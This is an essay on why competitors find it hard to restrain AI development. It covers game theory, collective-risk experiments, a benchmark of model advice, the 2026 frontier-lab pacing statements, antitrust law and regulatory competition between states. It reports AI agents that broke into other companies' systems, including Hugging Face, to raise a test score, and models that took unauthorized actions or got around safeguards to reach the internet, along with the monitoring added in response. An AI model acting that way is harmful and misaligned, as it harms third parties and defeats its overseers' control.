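The chance of a permanent lead also weakens the threat of retaliation, because a firm with such a lead need not fear its rivals' response. Suppose *d* is 0.6 and cheating is discovered after one year. Over the whole future, keeping the promise is worth 7.5 and breaking it is worth 7. If a year of cheating also brings a one-in-five chance of a permanent lead worth 4 a year, breaking the promise is worth 7.6, and the pact fails. The threat of retaliation therefore works better against rivals who automate their call centers than against rivals who might secure a permanent advantage in AI.

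Firms in an assurance game do not need the threat, but each has to find out whether the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh show that if both could see this immediately, they would never go beyond the point at which each prefers to stop if the other does, because a firm that stopped there would know that its rival would see it and stop too.

When firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop loses customers in the meantime to a rival that is still improving its technology, and the danger of a disaster continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until a disaster happens, although both would prefer to stop. The delay has to be very long if the danger is great. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, with time measured in years, an endless race is possible only if firms take more than 15 years on average to learn that a rival has stopped. With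 shorter delays, both firms eventually stop, but each tries to stop second.

Faster detection can also undermine an agreement to stop. Suppose two firms agree to stop on the same day, but each suspects that the other will never stop, whatever its rival does. Each is tempted to continue until it sees whether the other has stopped. If detection is slow, continuing is too dangerous. If detection is faster, continuing carries little risk, so both wait for the other and neither stops. If it is faster still, a firm can safely stop first, because a reasonable rival will soon notice and follow.

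In the same example, suppose each firm thinks the other has only about an 8% chance of being reasonable. Stopping together can work if news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, and stopping first works if it takes less than about seven months. At delays in between, the firms always race to disaster. An inspection system that shortened the delay from three years to one would therefore make matters worse, while one that shortened it to three months would help. With more trust, the firms would be less sensitive to the delay. This example depends on a very high risk of disaster and on the assumption that a firm that stops can never restart. If firms could restart, they would also need some way to keep each other from doing so.

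### Experiments on avoiding a shared disaster

Experiments offer some evidence of whether people restrain themselves when doing so would benefit all of them. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a 2008 experiment in which Manfred Milinski and colleagues put people into groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, each person paid €0, €2 or €4 into a fund for action on climate change. If a group collected €120, its members kept whatever they had not paid. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game.

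An equal share of the target was €20, which left each person with €20. If nobody paid anything, each could expect to keep €4 at the 90% risk, €20 at the 50% risk and €36 at the 10% risk. Reaching the target clearly benefited everyone only at the 90% risk. That version resembled an assurance game, because someone who was sure that the others would pay €100 between them did better to pay the last €20 and keep €20 than to pay nothing and expect €4.

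Even so, only about half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, although players could see after each round what the others had paid. Players paid more when the risk was higher, but according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups missed the target by a small margin. This is the worst way to fail, because the players have already paid a good deal and will probably lose the rest.

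These players knew how much they needed to collect. Suppose instead that the target could be anything between €60 and €180, with every amount equally likely, and that the other five people will pay €100. If the risk of loss is still 90%, someone who pays €20 raises the group's chance of success from 33% to 50% but can expect to keep only €11, compared with €16 if they pay nothing. When the target was known, the last €20 determined whether the group succeeded, but here it only improves the odds, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

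According to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) showed that uncertainty about the threshold can turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, and found in experiments that people are then unlikely to cooperate. People are likely to cooperate when they know the threshold, especially if they can talk and observe one another.

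*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews several such experiments and comes to a similar conclusion. Groups can usually stay on the safe side of a known threshold, but an uncertain one makes disaster almost inevitable. People still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

The results of these experiments are discouraging for attempts to limit a gradual loss of skills and control. Nobody knows how many accountants a profession must train to keep its skills, or how many decisions people can hand to machines before they can no longer take them back. There may be no such threshold, only a steady loss. In either case, one firm's restraint makes little visible difference, and each firm can tell itself that one more round of automation will not be decisive. Warning of a point of no return might produce more restraint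 than warning of gradual decline, but only if people believe that the point exists. Unlike the players in these experiments, companies can hire lawyers, write contracts and lobby for a law.

### What AI models recommend

Managers may also take advice from AI models on whether to hold back. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 stories about risks from AI, each built around one of six simple games. Each model read the story from each side separately and recommended an action for that side. The two recommendations together produced the highest total payoff in 61% of cases overall, but in only 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of the assurance games. Results varied widely between models.

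| Model | Success in prisoner's dilemmas | Success in assurance games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

In theory, restraint should be easier in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash fits this pattern, but Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 recommended joint restraint more often in the prisoner's dilemmas. All these models are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026, which may behave differently.

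One of the stories is narrated by the chief strategy officer of one of two dominant AI platforms, both of which can do most office work better and more cheaply than people. Each company must choose between phasing in automation, with job guarantees, and automating fully as fast as it can. If both phase it in, they give up some profit but keep social stability and political goodwill. If only one does, it loses its clients to the other. If both automate fully, they make short-term profits but cause mass unemployment and unrest, and governments may ban or cap their systems.

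The story is written so that both companies end up worse off if both automate fully. Researchers can therefore use it to test what an AI model recommends to firms in a prisoner's dilemma, but it is not evidence that real AI companies are in one. In the layoffs model, for example, owners gain from full automation if AI is cheap and easy enough to integrate.

The models' restraint also depended on how the researchers presented the choice. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, success fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. When they presented the prisoner's dilemmas as numbers alone, the models chose the Nash equilibrium, in which neither side holds back, about 91% of the time. A manager who asks for advice with a spreadsheet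 may therefore get a more selfish answer than one who describes what is at stake.

In the main test, each model effectively played against itself. When the researchers paired different models, success in the prisoner's dilemmas was 13 points lower, because a cooperative model often met one that took advantage of it. If companies rely on different models for advice, a company that gets more restrained advice could lose business to the others.

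Cobben and colleagues also tried several remedies on six of the models. Adding a trusted mediator who recommended the best joint action raised success by 31 points, although this may show only that models follow recommendations. Telling a model that the other side had signed a binding contract to cooperate raised success by just 3 points. In a prisoner's dilemma, the model is still tempted to cheat because such a contract binds only the other side. In Chicken, models that expected the other driver to swerve because of the contract often drove straight on, and crashes rose from 6% to 38%.

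## The frontier AI companies' attempt to slow together in 2026

In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies publicly agreed that they should develop AI more slowly. They admitted that they would fall behind if they slowed, and some asked the government to help them slow together. This is the fullest test of the argument so far, because the competitors asserted most of its premises. The case concerns the automation of other people's jobs less than the automation of AI development, in which AI systems take over building their successors.

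### The 2023 letter and the policies that followed

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter calling on AI labs to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) attributes this to the race between labs, in which none could be confident that the others would pause too.

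Amodei (2026) gives a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If other lab leaders agreed, the letter failed because they saw nothing to gain from a pause, and they would have turned down even one that bound everyone.

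The companies' safety policies also came to depend on what their rivals did. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the company may relax its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirms the change in risk and announces the adjustment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. Under the 2026 version, Anthropic would delay development until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a lead over its rivals.

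Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of a rival and needs five months to make a model safe. Under the 2026 policy, it would wait two months and could then proceed with three months of safety work unfinished. If it had no lead, the policy would not require it to wait at all. A rule like this limits how much ground a company loses by waiting, but it also requires less caution as the race gets closer.

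### From a conditional offer to a public endorsement

On June 4, 2026, the Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company, published an essay on AI that builds its own successors. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the essay as a call for the major labs to slow down or pause, but the wording Felstead quotes is more cautious. Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option to do so, and that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if its closest competitors verifiably did the same.

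In effect, Anthropic was claiming to be in an assurance game. Its terms were demanding, because well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Anthropic would also give up nothing until the others accepted. Fudan University points out that the company had reportedly filed to go public days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion.

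That summer, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to raise their score in a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number of signatories later rose to 1,386. They wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that automation.

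The signatories did not ask any company to slow down, name a speed or date, or promise to use the tools once somebody had built them. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. That may be partly because someone who opposed slowing in 2026 could still sign to have the option later. According to The AI Daily Brief, critics quickly objected that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. But each company can stop only its own work, and the signatories were worried about the work at all of them.

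The two leading companies were still acting separately in August. On August 18, OpenAI paused some model work after finding that its next model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In June, Anthropic had offered to slow down if others did, but a partial pause by one rival fell well short of its conditions.

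Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m. on Saturday, September 12. He wrote that two things had persuaded him: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face breach had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training.

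An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Within nine hours, the four rivals had agreed on a direction, but they had not agreed to anything that would limit how fast any of them trained a model.

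In *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, Parekh (2026) lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the supporters of a joint slowdown but notes that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days before. Nvidia sells the chips companies use to train AI, so it could lose sales if all its customers slowed at once.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, argued that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. The same night, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation to their own advantage. But a company that sincerely wanted to slow down could also refuse to do so alone, out of the same concern that adversaries would catch up.

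On September 14, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax." The White House then published an accord on superintelligence. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the accord favored evaluators inside companies across the industry. By early November, Trump was saying that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

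### What the companies changed

Both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in 2026, and each announced its own steps.

| When | Company | Step | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Paused its own model training | Its agents' breach of Hugging Face |
| August | OpenAI | Paused some model work | Signs that Astra posed critical cybersecurity risks |
| By September 1 | Anthropic | Paused training in some environments | Unauthorized actions by Claude |
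| September | OpenAI | Delayed training its most powerful models | A model that got around safeguards to reach the internet |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

Anthropic used its first pause to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes, the sealed-off systems in which it trains and tests models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. OpenAI introduced a system that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model and automatically pauses the work if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had built a similar tool.

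All but the last of these pauses followed an accident or a warning about the company's own systems. A company has good reason to stop training agents it cannot control, whatever its rivals do, just as the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had reason to drop its failing voice system. Such pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would accept a competitive disadvantage for the sake of others.

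Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run from November to January is a better test. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei's main reasons were to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company itself would get part of the benefit.

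Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that make models more capable to alignment and related work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Separately, it paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and it limited its own employees' use of one model. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture were by then working inside the company, and Amodei might extend the delay if he was dissatisfied in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

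One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. The evaluators could help settle whether the pause was real if they were free to publish what they saw.

A third reader defended Anthropic's refusal to stop completely on its own. If things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% when somebody else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. But any company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can reason this way, and Felstead suggests that every frontier lab may think so. They would then all keep going, each believing that it was serving the public good.

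*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that both companies had acknowledged that slowing down would put them at a competitive disadvantage. But investors did not seem to hold the November delay against Anthropic, whose shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter, or expected Anthropic to gain from the laws that Amodei proposed the same day.

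Amodei believes that good practices spread among competitors, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Altman's quick promise on evaluators fits this account. But a rival can admit evaluators without falling behind, whereas matching a training delay means giving up weeks of work.

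Amodei also concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races at once, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because even Anthropic's safety practices are far from adequate.

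The companies also disagreed about what to limit. Amodei wanted a waiting period before a new model could help improve the next one. Hours after his November essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people, with the limit changing over time. Under their plan, a developer whose model crossed a threshold would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before going further (凤凰网, *AI巨头同日表态*, 2026).

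A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring every company's models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). A waiting period would most restrict a company that relies heavily on its newest AI for research, while a ceiling on capability would most restrict the company with the strongest model. Competitors who all want to slow could therefore fail to agree on which limit to adopt. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

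Meanwhile, Google DeepMind was benefiting from the process that Amodei wanted to slow, the use of AI to improve AI. Its new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said this was partly why the company was releasing Gemini models faster, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网).

### Why a six-week delay may postpone danger by only days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of Anthropic's delay using its model of how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the model the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

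The estimate is so small because only the pretraining run is delayed. Anthropic's researchers and its existing models can keep looking for better methods, so the run that begins in January can use improvements that would have come too late for a November run. If the estimate is right, the company recovers at least 39 of the 42 lost days.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives median estimates for both waiting periods, assuming that companies apply them for as long as AI is speeding up its own development.

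| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A two-week wait postpones these milestones more than a six-week delay in pretraining does, because the wait recurs with every new model. But research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's forecasting model to estimate that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day wait. Both delays are shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for in September.

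The mathematician Olle Häggström considers an offer of 14 days close to useless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he writes that he should have said 85 instead of 50, and he thinks the driver needs to stop.

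All these figures come from a highly uncertain model, and they measure when dangerous capabilities arrive, not how well prepared people are by then. If 100 more people working on alignment find a serious flaw in six weeks, the delay could be worthwhile even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only three days. But a delay that slows progress so little probably does little to weaken Anthropic's competitive position, so it is weak evidence that the company would accept a large competitive disadvantage.

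### Why a pause that works may be illegal

If rivals would slow down once they were sure the others would too, they could sign an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. In the United States, such an agreement might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, which forbids "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade".

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, and Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are a standard example. If four carmakers agreed to release no new models for a year, a court would normally not consider whether the pause made the roads safer. An agreement among four AI companies to stop developing and releasing models would be very similar.

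The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails a test, its developer stops certain work. The other developers hear of the result and stop related work. They all resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Felstead compares several versions of this plan. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the labs sign a contract with one another to pause, they are promising to restrict supply, and a court could condemn the contract outright. A third version, in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses, is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

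A pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit to it, notify one another, verify compliance and punish anyone who cheats. But a court could use these same features as evidence of an agreement and its terms. An informal understanding would leave less evidence, but it would also give each company less reason to trust the others. Trapped competitors therefore face the most legal risk if they make the kind of agreement they need, and the least if they rely on an informal understanding, which the 2023 letter had already shown to be weak.

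Companies could argue that they are protecting the public, a defense the Supreme Court rejected when engineers made it in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' professional association had banned competitive bidding and argued that competing on price would lower the quality of engineering and endanger public safety. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It read the act as Congress's decision in favor of competition, so an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was dangerous.

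Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from them. But a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government doesn't.

Other lawyers see more room for cooperation. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing legal routes allow frontier companies to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether rivals who slow the release of new capabilities for safety need special protection, or whether courts can already recognize genuine and narrow safety cooperation. But joint research on testing is easier to defend than a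 joint limit on speed, and only a limit on speed would relieve the pressure to race.

### The lawsuit and the request for an exemption

On September 18, within a week of the endorsements, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products and that this reduced the value of customers' subscriptions. They want triple damages and an order against the slowdown.

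Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes a complaint that relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents. The plaintiffs say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance.

The plaintiffs also argue that asking for an antitrust waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent. Amodei had written that the companies would need a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a law. The day after that, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

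The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. According to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. In late September the case was at its earliest stage, and no court had ruled on whether the public statements amounted to an agreement.

The companies can answer that they praised an essay without agreeing to a limit, and the endorsements specified no speed, date or penalty. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman had also stressed that "pacing is not stopping". Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work may be harder to explain, depending on what the companies discussed. Whatever its outcome, the suit gives each company a reason to announce future steps alone, as Anthropic did in November when it called its measures voluntary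 and unilateral.

The government has not offered the companies protection from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law with the Justice Department. On September 15 he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He was speaking for himself, but *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) called his remarks the first public sign of the administration's view.

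The companies nevertheless asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In his September essay, Amodei had asked for something narrower. A broad exemption is harder to defend because it could also cover deals unrelated to safety.

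### A cartel, a moat or a safety measure

Critics have good reason to suspect a cartel. Companies that agree to improve their products more slowly can spend less on computing and research while charging customers the same, so they could profit from the agreement even if AI posed no danger. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they would allow some safety talks between companies and propose a structure for them.

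Felstead supports coordination but shares part of this worry. He opposes any general exemption for AI companies and wants a narrow mechanism, with conditions that stop it from becoming a cover for collusion. Customers also have more at stake than the value of their subscriptions, because a catastrophe would harm them too. Whether they would gain from a joint slowdown depends on how much it reduced the danger, which neither the companies nor the plaintiffs have measured.

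Many people suspect that established companies want to protect themselves. One online commenter quoted by InfoQ thought Anthropic was using the panic to get something like a federal bank charter, and that OpenAI wanted a freeze before its money ran out. The commenter believed neither company wanted to compete with Google, open-source developers or China until it was a protected monopoly. Another commenter hoped Google would crush them both.

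Some of Amodei's positions fit this suspicion badly. He wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and he opposes letting companies escape liability by complying with AI regulation. A company that wanted rules mainly to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite. A delay that binds only Anthropic also helps its competitors slightly. But a joint limit could still preserve the leaders' positions, so the exemption could do harm even if the motive is honest.

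Other critics object to companies deciding for themselves how much safety is enough. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that the industry will not restrain itself, and that evaluators invited by a company, unlike bank supervisors, are not backed by government penalties. Berkowitz suggests that the companies may have backed a slowdown in September because it was their only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by someone else.

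Amodei accepts part of this objection. He wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, and in November he proposed legislation that would let the government block dangerous training and releases. Felstead thinks a legal duty to stop at defined thresholds would also be the cleanest answer to the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Elected officials would then set the terms of the slowdown instead of the companies that stand to profit from it. But in June, Felstead considered such a law the least likely solution in the near term.

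## Competition between states

Politicians often warn that a country that limits AI will fall behind. They may mean that companies will invest elsewhere, that the country's economy will grow more slowly than a rival's, or that its armed forces will become weaker than a rival's.

Losing investment is usually the mildest of these. Suppose a country requires a person to review every automated loan decision, and a bank moves 1,000 jobs across the border to avoid the rule. The country loses the jobs and the taxes on them, but it keeps every business that cannot move, and it may win the bank back by repealing the rule. If the neighboring country had the same rule, the bank would have no reason to leave.

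Slower growth is harder to judge, because most of the loss doesn't depend on what rivals do. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and one restrains automation and grows by 1% a year while the other grows by 3%. After 20 years, the restrained country's economy is 22% larger than it was, but only about two-thirds the size of the other's. It would have given up the extra income even if the other country had slowed too. The competitive penalty is only what it loses by being relatively smaller, such as skilled workers who emigrate or influence over trade rules. The economist Paul Krugman argued in *Competitiveness* (1994) that countries do not compete the way companies do, because a country that grows usually buys more from the others and sells them cheaper goods.

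In military competition, relative strength matters most. A country that doubles the strength of its army is less safe if its enemy triples the strength of its own. Restraint may do a country no harm for decades and then lose it a war, which no later change of policy can undo. The risk also varies between countries. New Zealand, which has no hostile neighbor, risks less by restraining itself than South Korea does.

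### Do countries undercut one another's rules?

The best evidence that governments compete for investment by lowering standards comes from corporate tax. The average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from about 40% in 1980 to about 23% in the early 2020s. Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008), in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?*, studied 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999. When other countries cut their rates by an average of one percentage point, a country tended to cut its own by about 0.7 points. This happened only among countries that let capital move freely across their borders, which suggests that governments cut rates to avoid losing it. However, rich countries' corporate tax revenue did not fall on average as a share of national income, partly because governments also abolished deductions and profits grew.

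Evidence on labor standards is mixed. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?*, found that when other countries weakened workers' rights, a country tended to weaken its own. The effect was clearer in enforcement than in the laws themselves. But Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, found that developing countries had stronger labor laws if they exported to countries with strong labor laws. This effect was weaker for actual labor practices than for laws. A government can therefore copy the laws of the countries it exports to, while competing with other countries by not enforcing them.

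Strict environmental rules can also drive away business. US counties whose air did not meet federal standards had to regulate factories more strictly. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulation on Industrial Activity* (Greenstone, 2002) estimated that these counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, relative to other counties. Some of those jobs probably moved to counties with cleaner air.

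Yet the United States as a whole did not give up its pollution rules to keep its factories. *Why Is Pollution from US Manufacturing Declining?* (Shapiro and Walker, 2018) found that factories' emissions of the main air pollutants fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008 while output rose. It attributed most of the fall to stricter regulation, not to factories moving abroad. *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky, 2007) found that US states adjusted their enforcement of federal pollution laws in response to enforcement in competing states. But they responded to stricter as well as laxer enforcement, so competition did not steadily weaken enforcement.

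Strict rules can even spread. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect. California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country, and carmakers met them so they could sell there. German companies that already built cleaner cars for California then had reason to support tighter limits in Europe, because some of their competitors there did not yet build such cars.

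The legal scholar Anu Bradford describes a similar effect in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). The European Union has a large market and regulators able to enforce strict rules, so companies that want to sell there have to comply. If making a separate version for other countries would be expensive, they sell the European version everywhere. Bradford adds that this works only when the target of the rule cannot move. European consumers stay in Europe but capital can leave, which helps explain why strict product rules have spread while corporate tax rates have fallen.

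Companies can therefore avoid a rule on automation more easily when it applies to how they produce something than when it applies to what they sell. If the EU requires safety tests for every chatbot sold in Europe, an American developer cannot escape them by staying in California. But if the EU required accounting firms to keep training beginners, a company outside Europe could do the same work with AI and sell it to European clients for less. Much of the erosion of jobs and skills comes from how companies produce things, so the record on labor standards is a better guide to it than the record on car exhaust.

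### AI rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Its strictest rules for permitted uses cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. For these systems, companies have to manage the risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system.

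These duties were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the first date to December 2, 2027, and the second to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 gave mainly practical reasons for the delay. Technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and some member states had not yet chosen authorities to enforce the law. The Commission argued that applying the duties without standards or guidance would raise companies' costs. But it also presented the proposal as part of a program to make Europe more competitive. A few months earlier, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a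 two-year pause to help Europe compete.

The official explanation is plausible, because companies cannot easily follow unfinished standards. It would be less plausible if the EU postponed the duties again once the standards were ready, or removed the duties. The same amendment also tightened the rules in one area by banning AI apps that make fake nude images of people.

In the United States, the dispute is over whether states may regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. He argued in the order that 50 different sets of rules would hold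 back American companies in a race with adversaries.

Opponents of AI regulation want a federal ban on state laws partly because a strict law in a large state can affect the whole country. They would have little need for a ban if states were mainly undercutting one another to attract AI companies. California passed a law on the safety of frontier AI in September 2025. New York followed in December, after its governor negotiated changes that brought its bill closer to California's. Colorado, however, delayed its law on high-risk AI from February to June 2026 after technology companies objected.

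States compete more openly for data centers, which companies can build almost anywhere with enough land and power. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, reported in *Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (2025) that at least ten states were each losing more than $100 million a year in taxes by exempting data centers. Other states can therefore undercut a tax on data centers more easily than a rule on the AI that people use.

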